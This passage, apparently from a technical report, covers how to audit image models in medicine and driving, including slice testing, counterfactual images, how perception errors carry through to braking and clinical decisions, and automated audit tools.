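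The calculation doesn't apply to methods such as Domino, which use the errors to form the clusters. A cluster built around errors has a high error rate by construction, so its p-value is meaningless.

The auditor can fix this by setting aside part of the data before the search begins, or by collecting more afterwards. The auditor writes down a rule for membership, such as "cyclists at night with a street lamp behind them", and someone who can't see the model's output picks the new cases that fit. For a slice found in the search above, the auditor could require at least 16 errors in 100 new cases. A slice with the ordinary 10% error rate would meet that requirement about 4% of the time, and a slice with a true error rate of 25% would meet it about 99% of the time. If the auditor tests several slices, the requirement has to be stricter, as with the pass marks earlier. The auditor should report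 the error rate from the new cases, because the original rate is probably too high even for a slice that does have a raised error rate.

### Testing for a spurious feature

Confirming a slice shows that the model does badly on a group, but may not show why. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so many chest X-rays of the condition show a drain, and *Domino* cites work in which models had learned to rely on it. Such a model tends to miss the condition in patients without a drain, including untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

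The auditor can cover the drain and see whether the predicted probability falls. Any patch makes an X-ray look odd and hides some of the lung, so the auditor also covers an area of equal size elsewhere. If the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.35 when the patch covers the drain but only to 0.88 when it covers the other area, the drain or something next to it affects the prediction. The auditor can also paste a drain into a healthy patient's X-ray and see whether the probability rises. The auditor should run these tests on both models, because Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

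Auditors can use matched cases to test whether a chest drain affects the model's results, without editing the image. They pair patients with and without a drain who have the same age, sex, X-ray view and size of lung collapse, then compare how often the model detects the collapse in each group. A difference could still come from something the records leave out, such as how ill the patients were.

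*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used slice discovery to investigate why X-ray models perform differently for men and women. It recovered the chest-drain shortcut and suggested a new one, in which models use ECG cables as a cue for partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis). Its results suggest that a difference in how often men and women have drains helps explain the gap, and that biology is not the main reason. For example, if a model finds 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% without, regardless of sex, and 60% of the men with the condition have a drain but only 40% of the women do, the model finds 78% of the men's cases and 72% of the women's. Retraining on more X-rays of women with the same share of drains would leave that gap in place. The paper urges caution, partly because two sets of annotations for the same X-ray collection differ significantly in how many patients with collapsed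 lungs have a drain.

The property that defines a slice may also be only part of the cause of its errors. In the bird photographs, the known weak group was land birds in front of water. Konforti and colleagues found that their model still classified about 80% of these birds correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors. In one group of errors, the model had also estimated the bird's size incorrectly, and size in that collection is a strong clue to whether a bird is a water bird.

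Saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, can suggest what to cover. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes such maps as approximations and warns that a model can be "right for the wrong reason". A map shows where the model is sensitive, but not which property of that area it uses. If a map highlights only the lung, for example, the model might be responding to the scanner's noise pattern inside the lung or to a drain that crosses it.

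Automated tools such as SeFaR and causality-driven audits take over some of these tests, and a later section examines how far to trust them.

### Counterfactual images: the retinal study

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. If changing the answer from "healthy" to "diseased" adds lesions to the scan, the model may be relying on them. If it adds a hospital's logo, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

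Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generated such images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. To alter a photograph of a retina, they ran the noise-adding process halfway and then used the model to remove the noise. At each removal step, a classifier's gradient pushed the image towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty kept it close to the original.

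An ordinary classifier often gave poor guidance, because its prediction can flip after changes too faint to see. Guidance from classifiers trained with TRADES, the adversarial training method described earlier, produced clearly visible lesions. But these classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary one. Their accuracy was 90.0% compared with 92.4%, and their balanced accuracy was 74.4% compared with 80.7%. The researchers therefore combined the two types by keeping the TRADES classifier's gradient within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's.

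Six eye doctors and four AI researchers viewed sets of two real photographs and one generated image. They identified the generated image 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. In a second test, five eye doctors graded 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones correctly. This result probably overstates the quality of a typical generated image, because the researchers chose images that had already fooled more than five participants and had made the classifier give the intended answer.

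At the chosen penalty strength, the classifier still labelled 14 of 100 diseased retinas as diseased after the method had tried to make them healthy, and 1 of 73 healthy retinas as healthy after the reverse edit. Traces of lesions remained in some severe cases, so the classifier may have been right, but it could also have been using something that the diffusion model had not changed.

Even if a plausible image changes the classifier's answer, that doesn't prove what caused the change, because the diffusion model makes some of the edits itself. It removed lesions even under the ordinary classifier's weak guidance, presumably because it had learned what healthy retinas look like. It also smoothed the image and, with a weaker penalty, altered the blood vessels. When several things change together, any of them could have flipped the answer. An image made by mixing two classifiers is also harder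 to interpret, because it doesn't show how either one alone reaches its answer.

A feature's absence from the generated images is also hard to interpret. The images never showed the clouding or bleeding inside the eye that can accompany advanced disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may not have used these signs, but the signs were also rare in the training data, so the diffusion model may not have learned to generate them. Adding 2,631 images from other collections to the diseased classes improved the generated lesions overall, but severe disease still looked unconvincing.

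In optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section, the method gave diseased retinas a healthy texture but often did not correct their thickness. The researchers think the classifier might rely on texture as a shortcut and ignore thickness, although the diffusion model could also be the cause. To find out which is responsible, an auditor could change only the texture or only the thickness and record how the classifier's output changes, then compare real patients who differ in only one of these features.

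### An X-ray case and a driving case

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped X-rays by their mix of fine and coarse detail. For each image, it averaged the strength of the wave patterns at each frequency, then clustered images whose profiles had a similar shape. This method suits adversarially trained models, whose errors depend on frequency, although the classifiers in this study had ordinary training.

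The researchers trained one classifier for each of three lung findings on 39,000 X-rays from Stanford. They tested the classifiers on images from four collections, using 2,440 images for atelectasis, 1,698 for consolidation and 2,978 for pleural effusion. As a control, they divided the test images into random groups that matched the frequency clusters in size and in their mix of healthy and diseased patients. AUC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for all three findings and for every number of clusters from two to ten.

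This control guards well against chance findings in the clustering as a whole, but it can't confirm any single cluster. The comparison also pooled the four collections, so some clusters may have separated one hospital's X-rays from another's. When Halimi and colleagues clustered each outside collection separately, AUC still varied. Images with unusual profiles often had a lower AUC than the rest, but for two findings in the Spanish collection they had a higher one. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to check a case, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail. The method identifies weak clusters without changing the classifier, so it is still unknown whether retraining on them would help.

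The driving case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a commercial driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it in October 2024 and widened the investigation to 3.2 million vehicles in March 2026. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, may involve poor visibility, and that six more are under review.

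NHTSA grouped the crashes by a known condition, reduced camera visibility from causes such as glare and dust. It found that the system either did not detect the loss of visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In many of the crashes, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are separate faults, because a better warning would alert the driver without improving the system's ability to detect and track vehicles.

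Nine crashes can show that a failure happens, but calculating its rate would also require the number of drives in similar conditions that ended safely. The crash count may also be too low, since Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's view that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are either fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

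Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor camera visibility. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents had it been installed at the time. This estimate is retrospective, and the update could have affected the system without preventing a crash. NHTSA plans to examine how widely Tesla has installed the update and whether the new version warns drivers in time.

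## Following a perception error to the vehicle's action or the clinician's decision

The harm from a perception error depends on where it occurs, how long it lasts and what the car or the doctor does next. Average accuracy measures none of this, so an auditor has to trace errors through the rest of the system to the car's braking or the patient's treatment.

### What an error demands of the brakes

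Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it. For a stationary obstacle at distance $R$, a car with speed $v$ and reaction time $t$ needs a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}.$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that detects a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead must brake at 2.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it, assuming their reaction time of 0.3 seconds. They rate this braking as moderate. If the detector misses the vehicle for another 1.8 seconds, only 15 metres remain and the car must brake at 8.9 m/s², close to the physical limit of about 10 m/s².

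In tests of three detection and tracking systems on two collections of recorded drives, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. Rating the rest as critical still overstates the danger, because the collision check ignores lanes. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

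The score for a phantom object is the error's duration multiplied by the average braking it would require. A phantom that lasted 12 seconds and called for mild braking scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 1.5 seconds and called for hard braking scored 9.5 m/s. Ranking systems by the number of errors can therefore put them in the wrong order. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 versus 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms would require one and a half times as much braking in total.

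These scores don't predict how much speed a car would lose. The highest was 200 m/s, far above the speed of any road car, because the recorded car never reacted to the phantom and the braking demand kept adding up. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, but say they can't replace closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acts on the model's output and its movement changes what the camera sees next.

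### From a missed frame to a collision

In a typical driving system, a tracker links detections from successive frames and estimates each object's speed. A prediction module extrapolates the object's path, a planner chooses the car's path, and a controller steers and brakes. Many systems combine data from several sensors before tracking (sensor fusion). Each stage can absorb or enlarge an error.

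| Stage | How it can absorb an error | How it can enlarge an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Another sensor still detects the object | One delayed sensor shifts objects in the combined result |
| Tracking | The track continues through a short gap | A long gap or a changed label erases the object's history |
| Prediction | The system makes no prediction for a slow object | A small position error becomes a large one seconds ahead |
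| Planning | The object is nowhere near the car's path | The car brakes or swerves for a false conflict |
| Braking | Enough distance remains for a normal stop | A late detection leaves only emergency braking, or none |

Trackers can follow an object through a short run of missed detections but not a long one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more, for a total of 14, lead to a crash.

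Some commercial traffic-sign systems have a much longer memory. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), they commonly store a sign until the car has passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every moment when the system could detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that works only at close range would probably fail, because the system would already have stored the sign. The system can also store a false sign, and the paper finds that making one appear is, in theory, never harder than hiding a real one.

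Prediction can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the box around a parked car drifts half a metre towards the road in half a second. The tracker estimates a speed of 1 m/s, and the prediction module places the parked car 3 metres further over in three seconds' time, perhaps in the approaching car's lane. Whether the approaching car brakes depends on details that research set-ups often leave out. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, notes that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths trajectories and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly, so it might not predict a path for the parked car.

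An auditor can find the stage at fault by judging each stage on the input it received. *MoDitector* (2025) counts a planning error when the planned path hits an object that the earlier stages had detected, so hitting a pedestrian whom the detector missed is not a planning error. The method includes only errors shortly before the failure, because earlier errors usually have less effect on it.

### Why long runs of misses are more common than they seem

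Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of missing her in five given frames in a row would be

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032.$$

Now suppose that each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The probability becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.13,$$

about 410 times as high. The detector still finds her in 80% of frames, so its average accuracy is the same. But its misses now come in runs that average ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second.

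Over a five-second crossing, or 100 frames, the chance of at least one run of five misses is about 2.4% if misses are independent across frames and 81% if they are dependent. In the stopped-vehicle example, dependence raises the chance that any given 14 consecutive frames are all misses from about 1 in 6 billion to 5%.

Missed detections cluster in time because their causes persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Rain continues from one frame to the next, and glare, a possible factor in the Tesla crashes under investigation, can last as long as the car faces the sun. An adversarial patch stays attached to the sign, and attackers often optimise it to work over a range of distances and angles.

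Precipitation can also cause several position errors in a row, so *The missing link* (2021) allows the link between single-frame errors and dangerous sequences to differ by condition. In one of the paper's examples, repeated position errors make a car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's speed and turn left when it is unsafe. An auditor should likewise measure runs of errors separately in rain, in fog and at night, and report the longest gap for each pedestrian. Real runs may be longer or shorter than the 90% model predicts.

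In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to test how the length of detection gaps affects Apollo. They replaced its perception software with a model that switched at random between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead, which Apollo had to approach and follow to a red light. They varied the share of time in which the vehicle was detected and the average length of the gaps, with at least 30 runs for each setting. Average accuracy reflects only the share of time detected, and they argue that losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same period.

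An auditor can fit a similar error model to a detector's recorded misses in fog and use it in a simulator, without generating realistic foggy images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) includes missed detections and measurement noise in the mathematical analysis of the vehicle's control. Both approaches can reproduce only the kinds of error that someone has already measured.

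### How far attacks carry through

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception errors pass into planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that sensor fusion can amplify them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues put more emphasis on what can stop an error from changing the vehicle's action. An attack that removes a pedestrian from the lidar data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects her. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion, so the published success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of whether those attacks would cause collisions.

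Distance is another obstacle, because a false object has to seem close to make a car brake hard, and a convincing lidar object is difficult to create within 5 metres of a modern sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a way around this, in which an attacker creates a moving object further away and keeps it visible over many frames. The tracker accepts it, the prediction module extends its path into the car's, and the planner brakes. The attacker needs precise, sustained control of the false object, and the survey cites work in which misleading a prediction module for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one.

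They also simulated three attacks on recorded driving data:

- They switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's history, and the new track was too short for the system to predict where the vehicle would go.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The combined camera and lidar detector then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
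- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The system then wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

In the label attack, the detector detected the vehicle throughout, so an auditor who counted only undetected objects would have recorded no error. These attacks are proofs of concept on selected scenes, and no vehicle acted on the results. An auditor would need to repeat them in closed loop to see whether the car brakes or crashes.

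### Where image tests and driving tests disagree

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco compared image-level and driving tests on a range of image changes. They found 38 categories of changes in earlier research and dropped six that were too slow to compute or could make an image useless even to a human driver. They applied each of the remaining 32 at five strengths.

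The component-level test used SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a street scene and was scored by the overlap measure described earlier for bounding boxes. The system-level test used DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each strength in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road in time without leaving its lane.

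| Image change | SegFormer overlap | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Zigzag lines did little harm to segmentation or driving, while phase scrambling, which disrupts the wave patterns that make up an image, did a lot of harm to both. Impulse noise was among the worst changes for segmentation but hardly affected driving. Snow, sharpening and contrast barely changed the segmentation score but caused many driving failures in at least one simulator. Results also differed between simulators, so an auditor should use more than one.

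SegFormer's output never reached DAVE-2, so these disagreements don't show that later stages absorbed or enlarged SegFormer's errors. Steering may need less of the image than labelling every pixel does. To measure how perception errors affect driving, an auditor would have to run the image test on the same perception model that supplies the driving system.

The success rate also combines failures of very different severity. Increasing the colour saturation in Donkey Car cut success to 46%, but in all 27 failures the car ran out of time. Shifting the image sideways or vertically gave a higher success rate, 64%, but in all 18 failures the car left its lane.

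Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both models further on altered images, which improved SegFormer's segmentation and DAVE-2's driving in simulated weather. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2 continued learning on two new roads, with a conventional controller supplying the correct steering and throttle. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow.

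The paper reports a gain from 5% to 85% in dark, overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures before the extra training, and its other percentages match a total of 14 roads.

The altered images may also explain only part of the improvement. Both models improved in normal weather too, DAVE-2 from 64% to 78%, and both had trained on new scenes or roads. The study has no matched model trained on the same new material without the alterations. The alterations also included fog and snow, so those conditions were not entirely new to the models. After this training, DAVE-2 drove less smoothly in most conditions. In normal weather, its measure of side-to-side movement rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

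### From a model's finding to a clinician's decision

In medicine, the effect of an error depends on the model's role. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, lists several possible roles, including sorting cases by urgency, reading biopsies before a pathologist does and checking the pathologist's answer afterward. The study tested the model alone and says its results can't show how pathologists would use it.

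Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag brain scans, and radiologists read the flagged scans within 20 minutes and the rest within four hours. If the model misses a bleed, a radiologist may still find it, but hours late. False alarms also cause delays, because ten that take six minutes each to read keep the next patient waiting an hour. A model that only checks a finished report does less harm when it misses a finding, since the doctor's own diagnosis still stands.

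When clinicians see the model's answer first, the outcome depends on how often they correct it. Suppose a new scanner lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so the model misses ten more of every 100 cancers. If clinicians confirm 95% of the cancers it flags and find half of those it misses, they find 86 cancers in total, down from 90.5. If they trust the model more and find only a fifth of the cancers it misses, the total falls from 87.5 to 80, which is no improvement if they would have found 80 without the model.

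A recent reader study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured how wrong estimates affect radiology residents. The residents assessed breast-imaging cases alongside a cancer risk estimate, which was deliberately wrong in 150 of 300 assessments. They chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one (p = 0.008). Their accuracy on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings, fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.060). The less experienced residents accounted for most of the decline. Because a language model produced the estimates, the study is evidence of how residents respond to wrong advice, but not of how often an imaging model would give it.

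The effect can be much larger. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, but the radiologists believed they came from a real AI product.

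Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. The figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to rule out a small effect on very experienced readers.

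An improvement in average accuracy can also hide an increase in missed disease. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, AI feedback raised students' overall accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered it by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

### Why confident errors do more harm

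An uncertain output can prompt someone to look again. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a predicted cancer probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to a second reader, who finds 80% of the missed cancers in those scans. Two models each miss 20 cancers. Model A gives 15 of them a probability in that range, so the second reader finds 12 and eight remain. Model B gives five a probability in that range and scores the rest close to zero, so the second reader finds four and 16 remain. The models have the same sensitivity before the second reading, but model B leaves twice as many cancers undetected after it.

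Confident output may also make readers less likely to question it, though the evidence for this is indirect. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, they did so mainly because they trusted the output more than their own first judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that confident wording from language models could worsen overreliance, but found no study that tested this directly.

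Clinicians may follow a model's errors despite a warning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. An auditor should therefore test whether clinicians respond to the uncertainty displayed with the model's output. The auditor should also count the most confident errors separately, such as cancers with a predicted probability below 0.05, and compare this count between the augmented model and its matched model.

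### Choosing what to measure

For driving, the auditor can start from the definition of safety in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which is staying out of a set of unsafe states, such as being too close to the car ahead. Collisions are the clearest measure of harm, but they are too rare to distinguish between most models in a test of reasonable size. The distance left after stopping is more informative. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 20 metres to stop. It avoids a collision whether it detects a stopped vehicle at 40 metres or at 22 metres, but it has about 20 metres to spare in the first case and less than 2 metres in the second.

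The auditor should run the augmented and matched models through the same closed-loop scenarios and compare collisions, the shortest stopping margins and unnecessary hard braking. Without the last measure, a car that often brakes hard for no reason would look safe. The scenarios should include attacks as well as weather. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested whether a simulated car stopped safely at a stop sign carrying an adversarial patch.

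In medicine, the corresponding measures are how long patients with the disease wait for treatment and how many people without it have unnecessary biopsies or treatment. The acceptable delay depends on the disease, since four hours can be critical for a brain bleed but makes no difference to a slow-growing prostate cancer. Clinicians should read images with the augmented model, with the matched model and with neither, because comparing only the two models can't show whether either one helps.

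These outcomes can take years to appear. A cancer missed at screening may be found only at the next appointment or when the patient develops symptoms. Before release, the auditor can instead record what each reader would do next, such as discharge the patient, repeat the scan or order a biopsy, and compare those decisions with the confirmed diagnoses. The auditor can time the triage step directly by replaying a day's scans in the order the model would have ranked them.

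## Choosing and checking automated audit tools

Several research groups have automated parts of the work described so far. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each lighting condition or camera setting changes a model's accuracy, using images in which many conditions vary together. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, in which a language model plans a corruption test, runs it and writes the report. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeFaR, a tool that edits images by text instruction, for instance to change a car's colour, and looks for edits that make a model fail. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much five detectors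 disagree about the same object.

None of the four papers reports a test on an adversarially augmented model. An auditor using one of these tools therefore has to run it on both the augmented model and its matched model, and needs evidence that the tool works.

| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-driven audit | Labelled images with recorded conditions, and a graph of how the conditions affect one another | Estimated change in accuracy for each condition | Effects of conditions nobody recorded |
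| ModelAuditor | The model, a labelled sample and a description of the intended use | Scores under simulated changes, a written report and suggested augmentations | Attacks, and changes outside its 22 image operations |
| SeFaR | The model, a written requirement, images that meet it and a list of features | Edited images on which the model fails, grouped by feature | Failures caused by the editing itself |
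| Ensemble disagreement | Several models for the same task | Average confidence and its spread | Errors that all the models share |

### Causality-driven audits

A corruption suite changes one thing at a time, but a camera usually changes several at once. In dim light, it may open its aperture, which puts near or far objects out of focus, or lengthen the exposure, which blurs moving objects. It may also raise its ISO setting, which amplifies both signal and noise. Most high-ISO photographs are therefore taken in the dark, so a simple comparison of high and low ISO also compares night with day.

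The method of Drenkow and colleagues separates these effects in four steps.

1. List the imaging factors, and draw an arrow from each factor to every other factor it influences. The arrows may not form a loop.
2. Add the image, the label, the model's prediction and a performance measure $M$, such as whether the prediction was correct.
3. For each factor $V$, use the graph to find the adjustment variables $W$. These are the recorded factors to hold constant so that the comparison doesn't pick up some other cause.
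4. Estimate the average causal effect of changing $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_M(V: v\to\tilde v) = \mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)] - \mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)].$$

The notation $do(V=v)$ stands for the hypothetical case in which every image had been captured with $V$ set to $v$. Nobody has to retake the images. A random forest, a standard prediction method, learns a function $\hat\mu(w,v)$ that predicts performance from the adjustment variables and the factor. The estimate is the average difference in its predictions over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

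$$\widehat{\mathrm{ACE}}_M = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{w\in\mathcal{D}}\big(\hat\mu(w,\tilde v)-\hat\mu(w,v)\big).$$

Suppose a car's camera measures the light, then picks an aperture, an exposure time and an ISO setting in that order, each depending on everything before it. To estimate the effect of ISO, the auditor adjusts for lighting, aperture and exposure time. To estimate the effect of exposure time, the auditor adjusts for lighting and aperture but not ISO. The camera lowers ISO when it exposes for longer, so the estimate includes both the added motion blur and the reduced noise. Estimating the effect of lighting requires no adjustment, because nothing in the causal graph influences it.

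A made-up set of 1,000 pedestrians shows what the adjustment does. To keep the arithmetic short, aperture and exposure stay the same throughout.

| Light | ISO | Pedestrians | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Low | 540 | 95% |
| Day | High | 60 | 90% |
| Night | Low | 40 | 75% |
| Night | High | 360 | 70% |

Without adjustment, the detector finds 93.6% of pedestrians at low ISO and 72.9% at high ISO, a difference of 20.8 points before rounding. Within each lighting condition the difference is only 5 points. Weighting the two conditions by their share of the data gives

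$$0.6\,(90-95)+0.4\,(70-75) = -5 \text{ points}.$$

If nobody had recorded the lighting, the tool could only have returned the 20.8-point estimate, and the developer might have spent months on noise reduction when darkness caused most of the misses. An unrecorded factor biases the estimate when it affects performance and is more common at one setting than at the other. If its effect is the same at both settings, the bias is that effect multiplied by the difference in how common the factor is. Here, night lowers detection by 20 points and accounts for 86% of the high-ISO cases but 7% of the low-ISO ones, so the bias is 20 × (0.86 − 0.07) = 15.8 points.

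An auditor can use the same product to judge an estimate when a factor might be unrecorded. If a dirty lens lowers detection by 20 points and is 25 percentage points more common at high ISO, it would create an apparent 5-point ISO effect by itself. If that is plausible for the fleet, a measured 5-point drop is weak evidence that high ISO lowers detection. An unrecorded factor can also hide a real effect if it is more common at the setting that does less harm.

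The estimate also depends on overlap. Only 40 pedestrians in the example appear at night with low ISO. If the camera always raised ISO at night, there would be no such cases, but the random forest would still return an estimate based on how the detector behaves by day. The auditor should count the cases in each combination before trusting an effect.

### How accurate the causal estimates were

To check the method against known answers, Drenkow and colleagues generated ten random graphs of five corruptions each. For each graph, they applied the corruptions to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with strengths that depended on one another according to the graph. They then found each true effect by fixing one corruption at a chosen strength and regenerating the images. Across three classifiers with standard training, the estimates were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, while the typical true effect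 was a loss of about 5 points.

The largest of the 150 errors was 2.9 points. Such errors matter when the true effect is small. In one graph, a change in brightness altered the three classifiers' accuracy by −0.6, 0.0 and +0.4 points, but the estimates were losses of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4 points. An auditor who treated every estimated loss above 1 point as a weakness would have raised a false alarm for all three. Smaller datasets add random error. With 2,000 images split evenly between two settings and accuracy near 60%, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points from chance alone.

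The same experiment shows why testing corruptions one at a time can mislead. Mild impulse noise, applied alone, lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 29.1 points. In the eight graphs that included it among other corruptions, the loss was 6.3 to 12.5 points, probably because many of those images were already hard to classify. A developer choosing what to fix first needs the figure that matches the operating conditions.

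Drenkow and colleagues also gave the method incorrect graphs. Adding up to four false arrows raised the average error by less than 0.05 points, and removing up to four real ones raised it by about 0.4. They conclude that the method tolerates mistakes in the graph, but the test was mild. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair had an even chance of an arrow, so a graph had about five arrows. Removing four leaves hardly anything to adjust for, so if the error barely grows, the unadjusted comparison must have been nearly right already. Real cameras raise ISO almost every time it gets dark, which could produce much stronger confounding. The test also altered only the arrows and kept all five factors on record, so it doesn't show how the method performs when a factor is unrecorded.

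All of these images were simulated, because public datasets usually lack the capture settings that the method needs. In the version published at the WACV conference in 2026, Drenkow and colleagues applied a form of the camera graph to rendered scenes and tested six models that divide a picture into objects. GNM and SPAIR scored almost the same on overlap with the true outlines (57.8 and 57.5), but a change in lighting moved GNM's score by 12.7 points and SPAIR's by 3.1. IODINE's score varied even less with lighting but was only 42.9, so a small effect doesn't mean that a model is good. The ranking also depends on details of the set-up. The 2024 version described SPACE as one of the two best models and the more stable of the two, but in the conference version it scored 36.1 and lighting moved its score by 12.4 points.

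### ModelAuditor

ModelAuditor needs less preparation, because a language model makes the choices that an auditor would otherwise make. The user supplies a trained classifier, a labelled dataset and a description of the intended use, and answers a few questions, such as what equipment is used and how serious each kind of error would be. Two copies of the language model then debate which metrics to use, guided by the published Metrics Reloaded recommendations, and afterwards debate which of 22 image operations to apply and how strongly. The software runs the tests, by default on a 10% sample of the data, and the language model turns the results into a report with suggested augmentations for retraining.

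Kuhn and Buettner ran the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model, on an ordinary laptop. An audit took 5 to 10 minutes and cost about half a US dollar. These figures exclude retraining the classifier on the suggested augmentations and the time a person needs to check the report.

The chosen metrics reportedly matched the Metrics Reloaded checklist completely, but the language model's instructions included a summary of that checklist. The match therefore shows that the model followed its instructions, and is weaker evidence that the metrics suit an unusual clinical task.

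The main experiments covered three changes of source:

- In histopathology, classifiers trained to find metastases in slides from some hospitals had to work on slides from another, which prepares its tissue differently.
- In chest radiography, classifiers trained on the CheXpert collection had to find lung and chest conditions in ChestX-ray14, which comes from other hospitals and machines.
- In dermatology, classifiers trained on skin images from Vienna had to work on images from an Australian practice.

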